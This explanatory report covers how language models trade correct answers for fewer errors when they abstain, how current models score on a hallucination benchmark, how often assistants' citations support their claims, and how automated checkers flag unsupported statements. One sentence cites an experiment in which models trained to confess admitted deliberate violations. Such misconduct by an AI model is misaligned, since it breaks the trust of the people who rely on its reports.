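### Why right answers go with the wrong ones

If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, a developer who wants to remove the 40 wrong ones has to remove the 60 right ones too. Yona and colleagues call this loss of correct answers the utility tax.

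As the confidence threshold for answering rises, removing each additional error means withholding more correct answers. If confidence is calibrated, withholding answers at 20% confidence removes four errors for every correct answer lost. At 50%, it removes one error for every correct answer lost, and at 90%, it loses nine correct answers for every error removed.

To estimate the total, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They drew each answer's confidence score from one of two overlapping distributions, one leaning high for right answers and the other leaning low for wrong ones. They chose the shapes to resemble published results from real models. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from the overlap and not from miscalibration.

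The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28% of them, and that share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

"Error rate" here means wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Without filtering, the model gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones to 100 questions. After filtering at an AUROC of 0.71, it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and declines the other 59 questions. Five errors in 41 answers is a risk of 12%, or about one wrong answer in eight.

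Bringing the risk itself down to 5% would mean losing far more correct answers. The last column of the table shows an estimate of this loss, which assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. This is a simplification, but for the original target it gives losses of 52% and 27%, very close to the simulation results.

| AUROC | Right answers lost when 5 in 100 questions get a wrong answer | Right answers left per 100 questions | Risk | Right answers lost when risk is 5% (estimate) |
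|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 12% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 28% | 54 | 8% | 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | under 7% | 10% |

Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between the first two rows. In studies that Yona and colleagues cite, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies. Both models are old, but Yona and colleagues conjecture that even newer models may lack the information needed to separate all their errors from their knowledge. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which models trained to confess misconduct learned to admit deliberate violations, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations.

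Other researchers think that models represent the truth internally and that better probes will eventually read it. Yona and colleagues doubt this, because a single representation of truth would have to work for the whole range of obscure facts. They also argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts, and little from models identifying which facts they haven't learned.

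Results on SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 set of short factual questions, were consistent with this account. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. Some models were more reliable when they answered because they declined often, but they gave fewer correct answers overall, and no model scored high on both reliability and total correct answers.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

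*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides a further test, on newer models, because it records abstentions separately from errors. The benchmark, made by the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy.

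Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to say clearly if they don't know, because admitting that is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Let n be the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The benchmark reports three figures:

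accuracy = c / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / n

The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an abstention. It differs from risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. When the benchmark came out, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 (26% compared with 81%), but more than half of the answers from each model were wrong. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, while GPT-5 gave 39 right and about 49 wrong.

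The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the hallucination rate times the percentage of questions not answered correctly. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, which is the penalty L = 1 described earlier.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. The grading is also lenient toward hedged guesses. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two candidates, one of them correct, the grader should record the question as not attempted. Some replies counted as abstentions may therefore contain guesses.

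### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra

Google began giving selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for the model on the first version of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43.

The table compares these results with those of two earlier Google models, whose results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. All four models took the first version of the test. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published percentages, and the share wrong excludes partly correct answers.

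| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of answers wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 42% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 29% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 13% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 23% | 43 |

Argon gives 13 fewer right answers than GPT-6 Astra and about 11 fewer wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the benchmark could subtract only half a point for an error. Astra would then lead by about 54 to 46. With a three-point penalty, which suits a user who wants answers only above 75% confidence, Argon would lead by about 28 to 6.

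A doctor might want at least 90% confidence in a child's dose of trientine, which corresponds to a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer. Argon would then score about −18 and Astra about −107, both worse than a model that declined every question. The test prompt did not mention such a penalty, and the models might have been more cautious if it had. Still, 13% of Argon's answers were wrong, which is too many to rely on them for drug doses without checking.

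The gap between the two models is about what an ordinary confidence filter would produce. To turn Astra's results into Argon's, a filter would have to withhold 60% of Astra's wrong answers and 21% of its right ones. If the confidence scores follow bell-shaped distributions, that requires an AUROC of about 0.78, which is well within the published range. This comparison alone therefore gives no reason to think that Google has avoided the utility tax.

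### Did Google's models avoid the cost?

The comparison with Google's own earlier models looks more favorable. Argon gave about 5 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also almost 15 fewer wrong ones. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by less than one.

Gemini 3 Pro is a useful baseline because it attempted nearly every question. From Gemini 3 Pro to Argon, also a Google model, wrong answers fell by 81% and right answers by only 11%. Yona and colleagues simulated almost the same proportional cut in errors, from 25% to 5%. Their simulation implies losing 28% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85 and 52% at 0.71.

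Google's net score on this benchmark rose from 16 to 42 while accuracy stayed flat and then fell, so the whole improvement came from giving fewer wrong answers. This is also evidence that progress doesn't come mainly from learning more facts. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini improved on o4-mini in much the same way on SimpleQA.

However, these comparisons are between different models, and a newer model may be able to answer more questions correctly than an older one. The scores don't show how many of the questions Argon declined it would have answered correctly. If Argon could answer only as many correctly as Gemini 3 Pro, abstaining lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions. If it would have got 66 right when made to answer everything, it lost 16, or about a quarter of the right answers it could have given. The bell-curve calculation gives a loss of that size for an AUROC of 0.85. GPT-6 Astra got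 63 right while still declining some questions, so 66 is quite possible for a model of Argon's generation.

In a controlled test, researchers would ask Argon for its best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini. That model withheld nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues applied a semantic-entropy filter to Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, and it withheld a similar share of the wrong answers but only 6% of the right ones.

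So models can abstain without losing many correct answers, even when the comparison is fair, but both filters cut errors by well under 80%. Removing more errors would have meant withholding higher-confidence answers, and a larger share of those would have been right.

Argon also falls short of Yona and colleagues' simulated target of 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. It gives 7.5 on the first version, and removing the last few errors loses the most correct answers per error. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of right answers against errors, since readers can't tell from a single point whether a model is better or more cautious. Argon's results on the first version give one point on that curve.

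Artificial Analysis credits part of Argon's overall improvement to fewer hallucinations, but doesn't say how Google reduced them. Google could have rewarded abstention during training or put a filter on the finished answers. It could also have trained the model to be stricter about following instructions to admit ignorance. In that case, Argon might guess much more often for ordinary users, who seldom tell an assistant that "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer.

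Zong and colleagues found that models respond very differently to such instructions, so a low hallucination rate under the benchmark's prompt doesn't show how often a model will decline to answer in everyday use.

### Results on the newer version

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. The new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so most models score lower than before even though they haven't become worse.

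Results from the two versions can't be combined, because no single correction would convert both models' scores from one version to the other. Argon's hallucination rate is 15% on the first version and 4% on the second, whereas GPT-6 Astra's is 51% and 50%.

Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it 58% accuracy, an 11% hallucination rate and a net score of 54. On the same version, Argon had 48% accuracy, a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 46. Carbon gives about 4.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and Argon about 2, so both are below the simulation's 5% target. Of the answers each model gives, about 7% of Carbon's and 4% of Argon's are wrong.

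Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, and Carbon has the higher net score. For a user who considers one wrong answer bad enough to cancel out nine right ones, Argon still scores higher, by about 29 points to 16.

Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model when Carbon joined the leaderboard, had 68% accuracy on version 1.1 but a net score of 46. The difference is the number of wrong answers it gave, about 22 per 100 questions. Carbon gave 10 fewer right answers than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones.

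Carbon's results are harder to reconcile with a heavy utility tax than Argon's were on the first version. If its confidence scores were bell-shaped with an AUROC of 0.85, Carbon could produce these results only if it would get about 78 of 100 questions right when made to answer them all, which is 10 points above Fable, which declined few questions. Either Carbon could answer many more questions correctly than it did, or its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the methods in published studies do.

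The second explanation seems more likely. The published AUROCs come mostly from older models, and AUROC also depends on the questions. It is higher when a test mixes facts that a model knows well with facts it has hardly seen, and lower when most questions are borderline. If Carbon's AUROC is above 0.85, abstention on short factual questions loses fewer correct answers than Yona and colleagues estimated. The calculation is rough because it relies on an assumed shape for the scores and treats partly correct answers as abstentions, though some may contain hedged guesses.

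OpenAI's newest models have not moved in the same direction. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on version 1.1, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy should be at least the 68% of Fable 5.1. It would then give at most about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. But when it can't answer one of these questions correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it admits that it doesn't know.

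## Do citations make answers checkable?

The abstention scores above come from models that answered from memory. Most assistants can also search the web and link to what they find. A link helps the reader check a claim only if the page supports it. In the largest audit of 2026, only 1–2% of the links were invented, but fewer than half of the claims were supported by the citation right after them.

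### From a question to a cited answer

An assistant with web search can make mistakes in deciding whether to search, retrieving pages, reading them, writing an answer or attaching citations. If a doctor asks for the starting dose of trientine for a nine-year-old, the assistant might skip the search and give a dose from memory. It might find a forum post instead of the prescribing information, or find the prescribing information and report the adult dose. It might also give a dose from memory and link to a general page on Wilson disease that doesn't mention the dose. All but the first of these errors look the same to the doctor, who sees a dose with a link.

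Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from donated ChatGPT conversations to one model from each of four companies. When a model chose to search, they also collected its answer to the same prompt with search turned off. Another model then scored the factuality of all the answers on a five-point scale.

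| Model | Prompts searched, out of 1,000 | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

ChatGPT had searched on 500 of the 1,000 prompts in the original conversations. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the 1,000, so it skipped the search on at least 360 of those 500. The developer's instructions explain part of the difference between models. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. When they gave GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini, its searches rose only from 140 to 169.

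Searching improved factuality for three of the four models and slightly lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often. All four scored higher on the prompts they chose not to search (3.85 to 4.42), and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show whether searching would have improved the answers. The scores are also rough, since the grading model came within one point of the human rating on only 67% of 30 sampled answers.

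A model is probably most likely to skip a search it needs when the fact appears only rarely in its training data, such as a child's dose of a rare drug. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and to guess at the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess.

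If the assistant does search, the results depend on the platform. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 donated conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT's search returned about 14 pages per query and DeepSeek's about five. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok, but neither appeared in Claude's.

The model may then read only part of each page. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model write cited briefs on 63 research questions and varied how much of each source it saw. The cited sources supported 45% of the cited claims when the model saw 400 characters per source, and 58% when it saw 1,500. At 1,500 characters, replacing the papers the search had found with ones that human experts had cited on the same question did not change how often the sources supported the claims. When the model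 relied on its own search, however, it cited only about 40% of the papers that the experts had.

Finally, an assistant can cite a page it didn't use to write the sentence. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, about 5% of the cited addresses weren't among the search results. An assistant can also write a sentence from memory and attach a real search result to it, which is harder to spot because the link works and the page is on the right subject.

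### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. Suppose the assistant answers the doctor in five sentences and cites three sources: a leaflet on trientine for adult patients (A), an encyclopedia page on Wilson disease (B) and a guideline on blood tests (C).

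| Sentence | Citations | What the sources contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trientine binds copper so that the body can excrete it. | A | A explains this | Yes |
| Doctors give it to patients who can't tolerate penicillamine, an older drug. | A, B | A states this, B doesn't mention trientine | Yes |
| A nine-year-old should start on a certain number of milligrams a day. | A | A gives only adult doses | No |
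| The child should take it on an empty stomach. | None | – | No |
| The child will need regular urine and blood tests. | B, C | B covers the urine tests, C the blood tests | Yes |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 67%. B and C in the last row both count because each supports part of the sentence.

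A developer can improve one measure without the other. Deleting the link to B from the second sentence and the link to A from the third would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 60%. If the leaflet mentions the empty stomach, linking the fourth sentence to it would raise recall to 80%. Even then, the sentence about the dose, which is what the doctor asked about, would have no support. The scores don't reflect this because both measures count every sentence equally.

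Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. Chaganti, for instance, uses "citation recall" to mean the share of the right papers that the model cited, which is the 40% figure above.

### How often do citations support the text?

In the newest audit, published in September 2026, Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had a model compare each claim with the pages the answer cited and the other pages the search had returned. Between 30% and 46% of claims had support from the citation immediately after them, depending on the platform and on whether the answers came from donated conversations or the controlled test.

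The study doesn't make clear whether the 30–46% is a share of all claims or only of "grounded" claims, meaning those that at least one page supports. It describes the figure as a share of grounded claims but gives the other parts of the same breakdown as shares of all claims. If the figure refers to all claims, it is a strict estimate of citation recall. If it refers only to grounded claims, the share of all claims must be lower, because at least 15–20% of claims had no support on any page. Either way, the citation right after a claim supported it less than half the time.

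Many of the other claims also had a source. A link elsewhere in the answer supported some of them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims matched a page that the search had returned but the answer never cited, so the reader has no way to find that evidence. Better citing could therefore raise recall considerably without improving the search.

These percentages are less certain than they look, so comparisons between platforms are weak. Amani and colleagues used a different model to grade each company's answers, to avoid sending users' conversations to a competitor, and all the grading models were small or old. They checked the grading against people on only 30 examples. It matched the majority judgment of the human annotators 93% of the time, but the annotators agreed with one another only 78% of the time.

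*Deep research* systems, which write long reports from many searches, can lose a citation at more points because they divide the work among several agents. Typically, a searcher extracts or summarizes pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined three of the top-ranked open-source systems on 20 report tasks. They compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received to find where errors began.

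An agent could make four kinds of mistake: adding information that wasn't in its material, relying on material that had no citation, leaving out the citation, or keeping only some of the citations a sentence needed. Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets the searcher copied from pages were faulty. When the searcher summarized all the results of a query, 62.0% of its sentences contained a mistake, as did 70.8% of the researcher's.

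Much of that material never reaches the final report, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports to their origin. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of those errors. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes.

The error rate also depends on the model behind the orchestrator. In MS-Agent, which used GPT-5 for this role, 16.8% of the orchestrator's sentences had mistakes, compared with 92.5% in TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller open-weight model.

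Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and they gave it the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. Citation recall rose by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall. These are modest gains for a system that makes so many mistakes. The diagnosis is also approximate, because the automated method's labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of the 50 sentences they checked.

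### How credible are the cited sources?

A citation can fully support a statement and still lead to an unreliable site. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put every claim to four assistants in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check the claim and three from a user who already believed it. They presented the work at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, but the answers date from the second half of 2025.

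They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets for reliability. The table leaves out sites without a rating. The first two columns don't add up to 100% because some sites have a mixed record.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
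| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Low-credibility sites made up a small share of the sources, but an assistant that cites many sources is more likely to include at least one. On the war in Ukraine, which was among the worst topics, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them Russian propaganda outlets. When the user seemed to believe the claim, GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose topics where misinformation is common, so everyday questions probably lead to fewer bad sources.

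The effect of citing a low-credibility site also depends on how much of the answer relies on it. Qwen Chat seldom cited such sites, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in those answers drew on them.

Vykopal and colleagues also measured how many factual statements the cited pages supported, and found 74% for Qwen Chat and 83–86% for the other three assistants. These figures are far higher than the 30–46% that Amani and colleagues report, largely because Vykopal and colleagues used a looser standard, comparing any passage without a citation against every source in the conversation. Debunked claims are also easy to source because fact-checkers have already written about them. Those articles and other fact-checking pages made up 16–35% of the citations. So for well-documented subjects, the linked pages usually contain the support, but a reader may have to open several to find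 it.

### Audits from 2025

Four audits from 2025 found that citations were unreliable. In March, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and link to it. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. In April, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated check of medical citations. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements.

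In September 2025, the DeepTRACE audit of AI search engines and deep research systems found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. In October, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers.

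Invented links appear to have become much rarer since the Tow Center test, in which more than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 led to broken or made-up addresses. Amani and colleagues found that only 1–2% of cited addresses were probably invented, and for Grok it was 5 out of 1,943. The tasks differ, because the Tow Center asked for one particular article, while an assistant in ordinary use can cite whatever it finds. There is no similar sign that cited pages have become more likely to support the claims. A reader who only checks that a link opens will now catch very few of the remaining errors.

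### How much does search help?

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of search by testing the same models with and without it. Their benchmark, HalluHard, released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, another model generates a natural follow-up question, for three rounds in all. The tested models are instructed to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looks for each source, reads its full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports the claim.

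HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, if its details are wrong or if it doesn't support the claim. Its hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail in any of these ways, except in programming, where it is the share of replies that include an invented package, function or argument. AA-Omniscience uses the term "hallucination rate" differently.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
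|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Most of the gain came from research questions and medical guidelines. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

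The rates without search overstate how much of the text is false. They count an answer as hallucinated even if the model states a true fact from memory and only gets the paper's title wrong. This definition is still good for judging whether a reader can check an answer, because a true claim with a wrong reference is no easier to verify than a false one.

On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of such decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

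Fan and colleagues think part of the problem is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that can't open a paper has to guess the details from an abstract or a snippet. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2-thinking, which cited more research papers, so some of Opus's lead may come from choosing sources it could read.

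In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise over the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers.

Web search nearly solves questions that have one short answer on a public page. With search, GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, close to the limit set by errors in the test itself. Search helps much less when the model has to write several paragraphs and support each detail. The models in HalluHard date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Without search, the non-reasoning version of GPT-5.2 already had a hallucination rate 13 points below GPT-5's.

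### How retrieval can weaken abstention

Search can also make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions without the text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

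A developer would want a model to abstain less if the retrieved text contained the answers. To find out whether it did, Joren and colleagues sorted the questions by whether their context was sufficient, meaning that someone could work out a plausible answer from it. For the question of which country Ali lives in, a text containing only the fact that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. An automated rater applied this definition and matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

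When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident. For example, an assistant asked for a child's dose of trientine might decline to answer from memory, but if it finds only the adult dose, it may scale that down. Even with sufficient context, the models usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained, so better retrieval alone would not have solved the problem.

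Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the leading models were right on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came entirely from what the models had learned in training, some combined the context with one missing fact learned in training, and some were correct guesses between two options.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's verdict on the context with the model's own confidence in its answer. They trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from both, then withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were right by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain varied by question set, and one model showed no gain on one set. Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" worked less well,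 because they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

All of these models date from 2024, and current ones may handle missing information better. The low hallucination rates of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon on AA-Omniscience don't show whether they do, because that benchmark tests models without search. A developer who has trained a model to abstain when it can't answer from memory would need to test it again with search, including on questions where the search finds related pages but no answer.

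### What a citation says about uncertainty

A citation shows the reader where to check a statement, but not how likely the statement is to be right. The same kind of citation can follow a dose copied from the prescribing information and a dose the model recalled imperfectly. Support also doesn't guarantee truth, because a page that gives the wrong answer still counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. In the five-sentence example, the advice about the empty stomach had no citation but could still be correct.

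Whether a page supports a claim gives some indication of the claim's accuracy. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues found that claims backed by the citation right after them scored higher for factuality than claims with no support on any page. The gap ranged from a quarter of a point for DeepSeek to a full point for Grok on the five-point scale. But a link alone doesn't show that the page supports the claim, so a person or a program has to compare the two.

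For some questions, a link can still be more useful than a calibrated score. If an assistant gives a drug dose with a reliable 90% confidence, there is a one-in-ten chance that the dose is wrong. A doctor who opens a link to the right page of the prescribing information can check it in a minute. But the doctor can't look up whether a particular child will tolerate the drug, and for that question only a reliable probability would help.

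## Can unverifiable claims be flagged automatically?

A program can compare claims with sources faster than a reader can and flag each statement it finds no adequate evidence for. In tests, the best methods catch roughly 60–80% of the errors but also flag 10–16% of the true statements. When an answer is mostly right, more than half of the flags therefore fall on true statements.

### Four things a flag can mean

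If a doctor sees a mark on one sentence of a reply about trientine, there are four possible reasons for it.

| Reason for the mark | Example | What the doctor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence contradicts the statement | The prescribing information gives a different dose | The dose is probably wrong |
| The search found no evidence either way | No page that the checker opened gives a dose for nine-year-olds | Very little, since the dose may be right |
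| No evidence could settle it | "The family has no reason to worry" | This is an opinion or a prediction, so there is nothing to look up |
| The model's internal signal is weak | The model's activations resemble those behind its past errors | The model may have guessed |

A reader who takes "nothing found" to mean "false" will reject many correct statements. For instance, the models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered correctly even when the text they were given did not contain enough information. A checker with only that text would have found no adequate support for those answers.

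Most research systems nonetheless have only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", so a dose that the prescribing information contradicts gets the same label as a dose that no page mentions. The checker in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) is an exception, with three verdicts: true, false and not enough information. It starts with a single document and searches the web only if its verdict from that document is uncertain.

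### Checking a finished answer

The older of two designs checks the text after the assistant has written it. Suppose the reply says that trientine is an excellent drug for patients who can't tolerate penicillamine, and that the child should start on a certain number of milligrams a day. The checker then works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into single claims: that trientine is excellent, that doctors give it to patients who can't tolerate penicillamine, and that the child should start on that dose.
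2. It drops the claim that trientine is excellent, because that is a judgment.
3. It rewrites the other claims so that each makes sense alone. "The child" becomes "a nine-year-old with Wilson disease".
4. It searches for evidence on each claim.
5. It compares each claim with the search results and labels it. The claims labeled "unsupported" get a flag.

FActScore (2023) split biographies into single facts and measured how many of them a reliable source supported. On other kinds of text, this splitting often produces claims that no outside source could confirm, according to *Stick to What You Know* (2026). SAFE (2024) rewrites each fact to stand alone and checks it with a web search. VeriScore (2024) leaves out content that nobody could verify. If that content is left in, a checker can penalize an answer for its examples and hypotheticals, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out.

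*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that also looks for ambiguity before it splits a sentence into claims. To check "They will update the policy next year", for example, a checker needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year "next year" is. Claimify fills in such details if a group of readers would probably agree on them, and puts the inferred words in brackets because they are less reliable than the original text. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and sets all of it aside, including any clear parts, so a sentence without a flag may not have been checked.

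People also disagree about which sentences contain a factual claim. Three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft Copilot. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.44 in the first practice round but reached 0.72 after they discussed their differences.

### How many errors do these checkers catch?

Recent work has mostly tried to cut the number of searches. SAFE looks up every claim separately, so it searches for the same people and events repeatedly. VeriFastScore, from 2025, collects evidence for whole sentences and uses one trained model to extract and judge the claims together.

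The newest system, EAVer, is from September 2026. It groups claims about the same person, thing or event and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident in the whole group, it judges the claims without searching. Otherwise it searches and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it uses to judge the whole group. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this by imitating 1,447 worked examples. Claude Opus 4.8 had produced those examples with access to the correct labels.

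The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each system wrongly marked as supported. The first test set resembles EAVer's training data. The second, FaStFact-Bench, differs from that data and has human-labeled claims.

| System | Searches per answer | Errors passed, first set | Errors passed, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
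| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 69% | 42% |

Even the best systems fail to flag more than a third of the unsupported claims. These figures cover only the claims a system extracted, so any errors in claims it didn't extract are additional misses. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse than EAVer on the first set but came close to it on FaStFact-Bench, which suggests that a strong model's own knowledge is enough for some subjects.

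Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the systems flag true claims, but we can estimate this from their other scores. About 30% of the claims in EAVer's training examples were unsupported. If the first test set had the same share, EAVer wrongly flagged about 13% of the supported claims and VeriFastScore about 20%. EAVer catches no more errors than VeriFastScore, so its advantages are fewer searches and fewer false alarms.

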